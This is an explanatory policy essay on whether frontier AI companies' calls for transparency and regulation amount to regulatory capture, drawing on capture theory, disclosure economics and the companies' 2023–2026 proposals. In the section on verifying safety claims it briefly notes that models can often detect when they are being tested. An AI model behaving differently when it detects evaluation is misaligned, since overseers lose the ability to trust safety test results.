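# Can AI companies' calls for transparency and government trust-building coexist without regulatory capture?

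## What is regulatory capture, and why is it suspected in AI policy?

Regulatory capture is industry influence that turns a policy away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying airlines, drug makers and banks, and over the past few years commentators of very different politics have applied it to artificial intelligence. They focus on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, followed by Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies are few and rich, and they know far more about their own systems than any government does. They also keep asking governments to regulate them, which is unusual for an industry.

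That request became a national argument in the United States in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed that the whole field slow down. He committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to accepting embedded evaluators (outside testers and auditors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's) and called on governments to make its rivals do the same. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed the direction within nine hours on September 12. That night, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, challenged Amodei and Altman to slow down without waiting for Washington. If they would not, he wrote, this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

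Others shared the suspicion. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reported that the vice president felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging for regulation and compared it to a Trojan horse. From the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. On September 29, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described as formalized self-regulation. The accord is a voluntary commitment, meaning a company's public promise to a government, with no penalty of its own for breach. By the end of November, the developers were asking for binding rules again. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, noted that there had been no new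 law in eleven weeks, and Sacks repeated the charge.

Critics use "capture" to describe both too much regulation and too little, which causes confusion. Sacks expects rules so heavy that only the largest companies can afford to comply. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, worries about too little regulation. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, he called the companies' talk a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for real limits. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre, said in the same report that the companies wanted to set the terms of their own audits and pick the auditors, and were not asking for more oversight from the centre. The theory of regulatory capture covers both concerns, but it came to do so slowly.

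### From Stigler to corrosive capture

"The Theory of Economic Regulation", a 1971 article by George Stigler, is the classic statement of regulatory capture. Economists had mostly treated regulation as a way to correct market failures, such as a monopoly overcharging its customers. Stigler instead started from the state's powers to tax, subsidise, forbid and compel, each of which is worth money to somebody. An industry might want a cash subsidy, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, or a legal minimum price. Politicians can supply all of these, and they need votes and funds, so Stigler treated regulation as a market in which the highest bidder gets the rules it wants.

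An essay in ProMarket (2021) traces Stigler's answer to the economist Mancur Olson. Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with a little at stake. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million consumers one dollar a year and gives the proceeds to five firms. No consumer will spend an afternoon fighting over a dollar, but each firm stands to gain $20 million a year and will pay for lobbyists. Stigler therefore concluded that, "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. The standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former American airline regulator, which approved no new trunk carriers in 40 years. The Townhall column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) opens its case against Anthropic with this example.

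Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. But the phrase became associated with the article, as did the idea that capture means heavier rules that protect incumbents, the firms already established in a market, from entrants. Most people who accuse AI companies of capture mean only this kind, entry-barrier capture. Dickinson (2026) makes the academic version of this argument about technology law in *Law Proofing the Future*, reasoning that companies such as Google and Facebook will end up shaping the rules meant to constrain them because poorly designed restrictions have concentrated benefits and diffuse costs. Dickinson would have lawmakers rely on old, general law, such as tort and contract law, and write very little that is specific to AI.

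Stigler's theory had an obvious hole. If industries simply buy their regulation, they should get everything they want, and they plainly don't. Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, patched it in 1976 by putting the voters back in. Peltzman's regulator sets a price $p$, which determines the industry's profit $\pi$, and wants to maximise political support $M(p, \pi)$. Support falls when the price rises, because consumers vote, and rises with profit, because grateful firms help their friends. The regulator keeps raising the price until the support lost on the last small increase equals the support gained from the extra profit:

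$$-\frac{\partial M}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial M}{\partial \pi}\cdot\frac{d\pi}{dp}$$

Profit peaks at the price a pure monopolist would choose, so $d\pi/dp$ is zero there, and a small price cut costs the industry almost nothing while consumers still notice it. A regulator who wants votes will therefore keep the price below the monopoly level. The industry still gets something, and how much depends on how closely voters are watching.

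That last dependence matters in September 2026, when the midterm elections were 51 days away and legislators had discovered that cracking down on AI was popular. On Peltzman's account, this is when an industry should expect its worst deal and has the most reason to propose its own. Berkowitz read the chief executives' change of position in much this way, as possibly their only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. This reading doesn't rule out that they were also frightened.

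The idea about regulatory capture that people quote most often about AI comes from Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission. In 1983 he described the politics of Sunday liquor bans in the American South. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers supported them because customers bought from them when liquor stores were closed. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public, while the bootleggers quietly provided help and money. Yandle claimed that rules with both kinds of backer tend to pass and to last.

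Yandle's story fits AI imperfectly because his Baptists and bootleggers were different people, while a frontier developer includes both. Some of its researchers joined because they fear the technology, its investors would like less competition, and one chief executive speaks for all of them. Harrison Rolfes, a PitchBook analyst, told the Los Angeles Times that the leading companies were building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason. Investors could benefit from that barrier even if Amodei means everything he wrote in his essay.

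Two later strands of the theory describe influence that doesn't depend on money or votes. One is cultural capture, a term James Kwak, a law professor, used in writing about bank supervision for regulators coming to share an industry's views for social reasons. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) borrows Kwak's three channels, in which officials lean toward the positions of people they identify with, people they know socially, and people whose status they look up to. The idea is uncomfortable to apply, since officials may also agree with the industry's experts because the experts are right. The worry is stronger in AI because engineers, safety researchers, model testers and government advisers often come from the same few institutions and move between them. Sacks is partly making this complaint when he calls METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named as a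 possible evaluator, "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

Wendy Wagner, a scholar of administrative law, contributed the idea of information capture, which is influence gained by controlling what regulators know or overwhelming them with information. Wagner focused on the second method, in which a company sends an agency so many studies and comments, all pointing the same way, that the staff can hardly read them and outsiders give up trying. Wei and colleagues widen the category to include withholding information, releasing it selectively, and setting the agenda by deciding which risks people discuss and how they measure them. Of the kinds of capture, this one matters most for the companies' calls for transparency. A transparency requirement legally obliges a company to publish or report information, but not to meet a safety standard. It can worsen information capture if the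 company chooses what to measure and then reports it at enormous length, even though it seems like the natural remedy for a regulator who knows too little.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who had spent years studying the history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reversed Stigler's account. In a 2013 chapter in the Tobin Project's *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, which he edited with the historian David Moss, he argued that a regulated industry often wants less regulation and gets it. He called this corrosive capture, meaning influence that leaves rules weaker, narrower or unenforced. This can happen without repealing a rule, for example if an agency loses its budget or a definition gains an exception that fits one firm. The AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mostly about outcomes of this kind or about rules with skewed priorities, and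 much less about rules that keep startups out.

### What would have to be true

With so many mechanisms on the list, almost any contact between a company and an official can look like capture. Wei and colleagues guard against this by defining capture as requiring both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers that produced that outcome through an identifiable mechanism. The outcome may lie in the text of a rule, in how an agency enforces it, or in the design of the institutions, as when Congress gives a regulator duties but no staff.

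Lobbying alone therefore does not prove capture. Governments need to hear from the people who build these systems, and an engineer who tells a legislative aide that a proposed test would measure the wrong thing has influenced policy and improved it. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially in a field where so many of the experts work for companies.

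A benefit to industry doesn't prove capture either. When legislators write a rule without any company's help, a company that profits from it is lucky, and a bad rule is an ordinary policy failure. Capture is harder to judge when a rule serves the public and has large firms' support but hurts their smaller rivals, as is common. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Peltzman's example of drug approval. The FDA requires proof that a new drug is safe and works, and large companies can bear the expense far more easily than small innovators, but the requirement may still be worth having. Anyone who treats harm to small firms as sufficient evidence of capture would have to condemn most safety law.

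Carpenter and Moss (2013) complain that critics allege capture whenever a regulation disappoints them, and they propose a stricter test. Under their definition, quoted in Philip Wallach's review of their book, capture requires that an industry, by its own intent and action, move regulation consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward its own. Carpenter turned this into a standard of proof, under which anyone alleging capture must give a defensible account of the public interest on the issue, then show that policy shifted away from it toward what the industry wanted and that the industry intentionally acted to cause the shift.

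Whether a policy looks like capture depends mostly on what one thinks the public interest is. Take the proposal that outside auditors check every frontier model. Someone who thinks the danger to humanity is a hoax, as President Trump has said, will see a burden that benefits only incumbents, so the proposal will look like capture almost by definition. Someone who thinks a future swarm of AI agents could do catastrophic damage, as Amodei argues, will see a modest precaution and suspect capture only if the audits turn out to be ineffective. These two people can agree on every fact about who lobbied whom, but the word "capture" hides their actual disagreement, which is about how dangerous AI is.

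Showing a shift requires a baseline. Researchers can compare a bill before and after the companies commented on it, or a statute with the way an agency enforces it. In the American case there was not yet much to compare at the start of December 2026, because Congress had passed none of what Amodei asked for. The accusation of entry-barrier capture was therefore a forecast, and Sacks's own word, "bid", is accurate. Corrosive capture can already be investigated if the industry worked to prevent a law, because the absence of a law is also a policy outcome.

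Intent is the hardest of the three to establish, since companies seldom write it down. Even if capture were established, the regulation could still do more good than harm. In the conclusion to the 2013 volume, Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong capture, where regulation does the public net harm, from weak capture, where it does some good but less than it could. They think most regulatory systems are weakly captured and suspect that strong capture is far rarer. A writer in ProMarket concludes that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a regulatory regime, and adds that capture is difficult to measure.

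### Two motives for the same rule

Suppose two companies ask Congress to require independent audits of frontier models. The first believes the models are dangerous and that its competitors will cut corners unless the law stops them. The second wants the requirement because it can afford auditors and the startups competing with it can't. Both would send the same letter, and could quote the same incidents in it. Congress can't tell the companies' motives from the letter, however closely it reads it, and this is the central difficulty with every claim about capture in AI. It is more useful to ask where the two companies would behave differently.

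The two companies should differ first over rules that burden the company proposing them. The second company wants to burden its rivals and will accept a burden itself if theirs is heavier, so the test is whether a rule falls hardest on the company proposing it or on the firms behind it. Audits are a poor test because their cost is roughly fixed and weighs more on a small firm. A speed limit is a better test. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements, including speed limits on the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The version that VandeHei and Allen describe is a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next. Such a pause most burdens the companies whose models are best at that work, which in 2026 are the leading AI companies.

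If two leading AI companies are racing each other at ruinous expense, both may welcome a legal limit on how fast they can move. Sacks's complaint about a cartel is aimed at this possibility. Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult and would need government support. The Townhall columnist considers this concession the strongest evidence in the essay for the capture theory, since rivals who discuss how fast each of them will move have an antitrust problem.

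Sacks argues in a post, reproduced in full in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow it down themselves if they think it should slow down. The challenge is fair up to a point. A company that fears the technology, and fears its competitors' carelessness even more, gains little by stopping alone, so it has a sincere reason to want a law. But one can reasonably ask whether it is doing what it can alone, even to its own disadvantage. In September, TechRadar pointed out that no company backing the plan had named a model it would delay. By the end of November, Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen.

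A six-week delay is expensive for a company like Anthropic, so it is stronger evidence of sincerity than any number of endorsements. Sacks has an answer to this too: customers dislike unpredictable models, and a damaging cyberattack would expose the developer to lawsuits, so caution is also profitable. He may well be right, but if caution is profitable anyway, a developer's caution is equally weak evidence of sincerity and of a plot.

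The lawsuits point to a second difference in motives. A company looking for protection would like regulatory compliance to replace liability, and a weak national rule to replace stricter state rules, but someone who mainly wants safety has no reason to want either. Liability is the law's usual way of making a company pay for the harm it does, and the company pays more when the harm is greater. It would be cheaper and more predictable for the company to comply with the regulation, pass the audit, and then tell the court that the government had approved the product. Preemption, a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same matter, offers the industry a similar benefit when the federal rule is weaker, and Wei and colleagues list this among the possible outcomes of capture.

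Critics used this test against Anthropic almost immediately. Sacks accused the companies of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability". The Townhall columnist noted that Amodei's September essay didn't mention product liability, and called the omission revealing because Anthropic can afford audits, while liability "scales with what a product does". This reasoning is good because it commits the columnist to a prediction that Anthropic will ask for protection from liability when it proposes details.

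In November, Amodei instead asked for federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that compliance alone should not protect a company in court. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes these passages. They are real evidence against regulatory capture, and should partly reassure people who saw the September omission as a sign of it. But Amodei wrote them after critics had publicly named liability as the test, the essay isn't binding, and "most areas" leaves some out. Requests for federal law to override state law are suspicious when they would remove strong state rules and put little in their place, but a single national rule can also spare small firms the expense of following many state laws.

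The third thing to observe is whether a company asks for the same things in private as in public. Companies can easily call for regulation in essays and testimony, but the bargaining over definitions and exemptions happens where few people are watching. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, and industry organisations hired 85 percent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. They also cite reports of companies fighting the regulation of general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act, in years when some of their leaders were publicly calling for regulation. A company can praise a bill while its trade association works to defeat it, so the test is to compare the company's public statements with the amendments it proposed, the letters it sent, the positions of the trade associations it pays for, and the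 candidates it funds.

A mismatch between a company's public and private positions is strong evidence only of corrosive capture. A company that wanted to keep out competitors would ask for heavy rules both publicly and privately, so its statements would match. Detecting that kind of capture requires asking who bears the cost of the rules. Each comparison misses the kind of capture that the other can detect, which is one reason people who have only one kind in mind keep finding the evidence so clear.

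Amodei was publishing on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, which makes it slightly less likely that he invented the fear to sell a product. But we can infer little from that about what a company with investors to satisfy will want from Congress ten years later.

### When the accusation serves the accuser

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture have interests too. Wei and colleagues doubt that some of these accusations are sincere, particularly when companies make them in ways that seem self-serving. Their examples from 2023 include Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI startups, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Meta was giving away open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a licensing system built around a few closed laboratories would have hurt that strategy. Sacks is also a venture capitalist. The Townhall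 columnist says Meta is the competitor with the most to lose from the rules Anthropic wants.

The accusation may still be true. A startup investor may be the first to notice an entry barrier because he would face it himself. But a firm that would prefer no rules also has a reason to allege regulatory capture, since the charge lets it oppose regulation in the name of the public and against big business. If companies use the charge to defeat a rule that the public needed, the result meets Carpenter's definition of corrosive capture.

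It is fair to hold the accuser to the same standard of proof, which means identifying the public interest, what happened to policy, and who pushed for it. The observations about liability and cost also apply. Dickinson's position holds up well under them, because general tort law would apply to both large and small developers and could cost either a great deal. Sacks also points to product liability as the discipline that big developers already face. A useful test is whether people who prefer liability to audits still support liability when a bill would strengthen it, and when the defendant is a startup or the publisher of an open-weight model.

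## Why require AI companies to disclose anything?

A transparency requirement is about the mildest rule a frontier developer could ask for. Most companies could comply with a little staff time, so it would be a poor tool for regulatory capture through barriers to entry, though an industry that wanted to avoid stricter rules might well choose it. Whatever the motive, disclosure is worth requiring only if it achieves what its supporters expect.

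The fullest public case for requiring disclosure comes from California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have obliged developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, and asked a group of academics for advice. In response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) endorsed no particular bill but recommended that the state trust developers' expertise and verify their claims, beginning with more disclosure. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) gave a developer's reasoning. It proposed that the law require developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, and a system card, which reports a new model's tests, capabilities and risks.

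### The case for disclosure

Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, and they have commercial reasons to keep some of it quiet. In their California report, Bommasani and colleagues use the oil industry as a warning. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled the course of global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Academics were getting similar results, but governments couldn't see that the industry's own scientists agreed. Bommasani and colleagues don't accuse AI companies of the same conduct, but they say the companies are in a position to do it.

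Developers can disclose only what they know, though, and they don't understand these systems very well. The California report calls developers alone "simply inadequate" at understanding the risks, so it also recommends that independent researchers test the models.

Uncertainty about the dangers of AI is a reason to require disclosure. A government that regulates early may target the wrong danger, but if it waits for proof, it may act too late. A rule that mainly produces information lets it act early with little to regret if the danger turns out to be small. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that reducing uncertainty is arguably the main task of frontier regulation for now. Disclosure only works if somebody reads the evidence and has the power to act on it. Otherwise, gathering evidence just postpones a decision. Tobacco companies, for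 example, spent years funding organisations that called for more studies.

Disclosure can also make a company's promises legally enforceable. Suppose a developer announces that it will test every model for its ability to help build biological weapons, then skips the test to meet a launch date. It may have broken no law. An employee who reports it may also be unprotected, since many whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Anthropic proposed to fix both problems by making it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer that skipped the test but certified its compliance would then be breaking the law, so existing protections would cover the employee who reported it.

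This is probably the best of the arguments, since it holds even if no member of the public ever reads a safety framework. Its weakness is that companies still write their own commitments. A law of this kind penalizes a company for breaking a commitment but not for writing a vague one, so a cautious company lawyer will want the commitments to be vague.

Supporters also hope that published documents will let outsiders tell careful developers from careless ones. Bommasani and colleagues expect public, verified safety practices to produce a "race to the top". The documents have to be comparable for this to work, but two developers can test for the same danger with different methods and publish results that nobody can rank.

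Finally, disclosure is cheap because developers already produce much of this information for their own use. A fixed technical standard costs more and may not keep up with the technology, since evaluation methods go out of date within months, according to Anthropic. For example, SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold later combined with a minimum training cost of $100 million. As Ball and Ramakrishnan recount, OpenAI released o1 around the time the bill was vetoed. Much of that model's ability came from the computing power it used while answering, rather than from a bigger training run. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that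 any central regulator could adapt fast enough.

This argument is convincing for rules about technical details but much less so for rules about outcomes. A rule against releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen would still have made sense after o1 appeared, although the tests for it might have become outdated. A disclosure law also needs a coverage threshold, which can become obsolete in the same way. Ball and Ramakrishnan would deal with that by basing coverage on companies' research spending rather than on the properties of their models.

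### Why companies don't simply volunteer

According to a well-known economic argument, companies will disclose without a law if disclosure takes little effort and makes careful companies look good. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can't lie about it, but may say nothing. A sensible customer treats an unlabelled box as empty, because a seller with even three apples in it would have written "at least three". The seller foresees this and prints the true number. Paul Milgrom reached the same result independently that year, and economists call it unravelling.

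Suppose the quality of firms is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Customers pay a firm what it is worth if they know its quality, and they value every silent firm at the average of the silent group. When all firms are silent, the average is 50, so each firm above 50 gains by disclosing. Customers then value the remaining silent firms at 25, so each firm above 25 discloses as well. The average drops to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until nearly every firm has disclosed. Each firm discloses out of self-interest, because staying silent would group it with lower-quality firms.

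Now let disclosure cost 10. A firm of quality $q$ keeps $q - 10$ if it discloses. If all the firms below some cutoff $t$ stay silent, customers value them at $t/2$, and the firm exactly at the cutoff doesn't care which it does:

$$t - 10 = \frac{t}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = 20$$

Firms below 20 therefore stay silent. The cutoff is always twice the cost, so the worse half of the market would stay silent at a cost of 25, and every firm would at a cost of 50.

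Grossman argued that a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying when disclosure is free and anyone can check it. On that view, a legislature could adopt Anthropic's ban on false statements without the duty to publish, and rely on competition to get companies to disclose.

AI companies leave much undisclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 questions about their data, computing power, models, safeguards and effects. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The researchers rewrote many of the questions for 2025, so part of that fall may come from a harder test, but some companies did stop publishing information they had previously released. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. This supports Anthropic's point that a company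 can withdraw a voluntary disclosure whenever it likes.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a very good one. Unlike the customers in the apple story, real customers evidently don't assume the worst about every question a company leaves blank, or they don't care.

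### Where the apples stop resembling AI

Grossman's argument depends on buyers being able to check a seller's claim after the purchase, as they can by counting apples. He notes that nobody can easily check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its model poses a low risk of catastrophic misuse is much closer to the doctor's. Developers mostly support such claims with test results, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that a model's scores on safety tests do not indicate how it will behave once people are using it. Bommasani and colleagues note that models can also often detect that someone is testing them. Wan and colleagues found that companies seldom gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat an evaluation. They also found that no company adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with the tests, and a good score is weak evidence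 if the model may have seen the questions in training.

A seller of boxed apples knows what is in the box, but an AI developer often has to run expensive tests to learn the quality of its product. A duty to publish bad results gives it a reason not to test. If customers assume a product is average when the company honestly doesn't know its quality, a company that never tests gets the average price, while one that tests may get a higher or lower price depending on the results. So a law that requires companies to publish results but not to test could leave everyone knowing less.

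*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment using the disclosure game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was good and withheld it when it was bad, and many of the players on the other side were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. In the numerical example, suppose half the customers never revise their first guess of 50, and a firm earns the average of what the two groups would pay. Every firm below 33 will now keep quiet, even if disclosure is free.

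The most important problem is that the people harmed may not be customers. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, for example, the patients may never have bought anything from its developer. Customers pay only for the safety that benefits them, which is a small share of the total. Suppose the scale from 0 to 100 measures safety to the public, and customers will pay for a tenth of it. The safest firm in the market can then earn at most 10 by proving how safe it is. If the proof costs 10, no firm will provide it, even though the difference between the best firm and the worst still matters just as much to the public.

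That is a good argument for compulsion, and Grossman's result doesn't refute it, because in his model the product affects only its buyers. But it also weakens the hope for a race to the top. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, people can't opt out of AI's effects on society the way they can decline a cigarette. Someone who was never a customer can't punish a developer by switching to a competitor, and would have to vote, sue or complain to a regulator.

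### What disclosure has done elsewhere

Governments have required disclosure in many other fields. By a count quoted in The American Prospect's *sunlight solution*, the US federal government adopted 133 policies between 1996 and 2005 that compelled businesses or public agencies to publish information about their performance. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung describe such policies as what governments turn to when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical, which fits the AI debate of 2025 rather well. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen policies in the United States and abroad and found that they were frequently ineffective or did harm. The information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or useless to the people it was for. The book concluded that a policy has to be accurate, stay ahead of companies' search for loopholes and, above all, serve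 the needs of ordinary citizens. A long technical document about a model's performance on biology tests doesn't obviously serve those needs.

Some disclosure policies have worked, including one for drinking water. Since the late 1990s, American water utilities have had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations, and the larger utilities have had to mail it. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the mailing requirement cut total violations at the larger utilities by 30 to 44 percent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

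Households can't normally switch to another water company, so the utilities were probably not responding to lost sales. This is encouraging for AI, because most of the people at risk aren't the developers' customers. However, the water reports told customers about violations of existing legal limits. A disclosure-only law sets no such limits, so a developer is judged against the standard it wrote for itself.

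Even apparent successes of disclosure can rest on weak evidence. *Full Disclosure* includes restaurant hygiene among eight American policies with enough research behind them to judge. In 2003, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 percent when Los Angeles County made restaurants post hygiene grades, and the result was widely cited for years. Daniel Ho, who later became a senior adviser on the California report, re-examined it in 2019 with two colleagues and better data. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California just before the grades were introduced, and that admissions fell equally in neighbouring counties that had changed nothing, which suggests that the grades did not cause the fall.

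The tobacco industry shows how a disclosure rule can fail. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. The companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they kept the findings private and paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the first regulation came in 1966 and required a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line instead of stronger warnings, and they fought a proposal in South Dakota for a skull and crossbones. Weaker federal rules then preempted tougher state ones. Most of what the companies knew came out through lawsuits, which they settled in 1998 for an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

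The tobacco warning label was a transparency requirement and also a fairly clear case of corrosive capture. It gave smokers less information than the government already had, and none of what the companies knew. Anyone judging an AI disclosure law could start by asking whether it would make developers reveal a fact they would rather keep secret.

### Objections

Hardly anyone will read a safety framework, but the usual reply is that a few readers are enough. Bommasani and colleagues favour publication over private reports to government because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm. A company can also choose what goes into its framework, though a standard format would make it harder to leave out the awkward parts. That would not rule out information capture, since a company could still pick tests it expects to pass and publish more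 results than its few readers could work through.

Companies also object that some details are dangerous to publish and others are trade secrets. The California report argues that the industry is so secretive that it could disclose much more while barely harming security or competition. Developers could publish the general nature of a risk, report specific flaws first to the people able to fix them, and give commercially sensitive material to the government in confidence. These steps address most of the objections, but they don't make the most important evidence safe to publish. The best proof that a model can't help make a weapon includes the questions testers asked it, which may themselves be dangerous. Anthropic's proposal lets developers redact sensitive material, but outsiders can't tell whether a redacted paragraph is dangerous or just embarrassing, so someone other than the developer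 has to see the full version.

Disclosure requirements also raise a constitutional problem in the United States, because they compel companies to speak. Courts are more likely to uphold them when the required information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". The amount of computing power used in training should qualify, but a company's opinion of how likely its product is to cause a catastrophe might not.

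Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, raise the more troubling possibility that safety work can take the place of binding rules. They describe a pattern in which a developer commits to adding certain safeguards if its tests show that a model has reached a certain capability level, and presents those tests as rigorous enough to rely on. When a legislature proposes a binding rule, the developer describes the same science as too immature to write into law. In his 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei called the immaturity of the field "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Each claim is reasonable alone, but together they leave the developer's voluntary commitment as the only rule available.

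Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land to deprive the main fire of fuel. They don't argue that the evaluations are useless, and the mechanism can work even if everyone involved is sincere. They are writing about voluntary frameworks, so a disclosure law with penalties partly answers their concern. But if the law requires each company to publish its own framework, it raises the concern in a new form. It puts the state's authority behind standards the companies wrote, and legislators who voted for it can reasonably feel that they have dealt with AI.

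A disclosure law displaces other regulation only if that regulation would have been adopted without it. California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it before lawmakers turned to disclosure. A transparency law therefore can't have killed the bill, although claims that the science was immature were part of the fight over it. Bommasani and colleagues discuss this complaint as "transparency washing" and answer that a government should have a concrete plan for analysing what companies disclose and basing later decisions on it. Without such a plan, Yew and Judge are probably right.

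### When disclosure stops being enough

In June 2026 Amodei, one of the main advocates of disclosure, argued that it was no longer enough. *Policy on the AI Exponential* defended transparency as the right policy for the years when nobody could tell what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Stricter rules written then might have missed the real dangers and burdened companies with pointless paperwork. But Amodei wrote that the risks were now "clearly here", and he asked for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how serious a threat frontier AI could pose to computer security.

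This is consistent with the original argument, which always supported disclosure-only rules as a temporary measure. If a government asks only for information because it doesn't yet know what to forbid, it should start forbidding things once it does know. We would expect an industry that had used disclosure purely to fend off regulation to say that the science was still too young. Amodei said the opposite, which counts against the strongest version of the displacement objection, at least for one company.

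The essay gives less support to the claim that disclosure laws produce the evidence for later rules. Amodei attributes the change to what Mythos Preview could do, not to anything a law had forced a company to disclose. He also gives two reasons for having settled for transparency: heavier rules would have been premature, and measures of this kind "have felt like all that was possible". A policy can be the most one can get without being right for its time, and a legislator in 2025 who heard only that heavier rules were premature might have concluded that there was no hurry.

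The main change between 2025 and 2026 was that waiting became riskier. Evaluation methods still go out of date quickly, so Amodei proposes having a government agency or licensed private bodies do the testing, which would let the tests change without a new statute. Disclosure would keep its other uses under such a system, because a regulator that can block a model needs to know more about it than one that only collects reports.

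Anthropic's 2025 proposal called for regular review of which companies the rules should cover, but it did not specify what finding would end the disclosure-only stage. A legislature that followed it would have had to judge when the evidence was sufficient or ask the people who knew the models best, most of whom worked for the developers.

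## What rules have the leading AI companies asked for?

The leading developers have been telling legislators how to regulate them since 2023, and their requests have both grown and shrunk. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would set up a federal agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. Amodei testified that July that new models should have to pass safety tests, including some run by outsiders, before release. Microsoft also proposed licences for the most capable models and the data centres that run them. All three asked for strict regulation, but only in outline, and left Congress to work out what a model would have to pass.

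By March 2025, the top companies had shifted from begging for regulation to talking about growth and beating China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). Anthropic was a partial exception. When Congress considered a ten-year freeze on state AI laws that year, Amodei opposed it in a newspaper article and suggested a federal transparency standard instead (covered in *In 10 years, all bets are off*).

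Anthropic published its version of that standard in July 2025. It wanted the law to require a safety framework covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, along with models acting autonomously in ways their developers didn't intend. Only large developers would have had to comply. Anthropic's example thresholds were annual revenue of around $100 million, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

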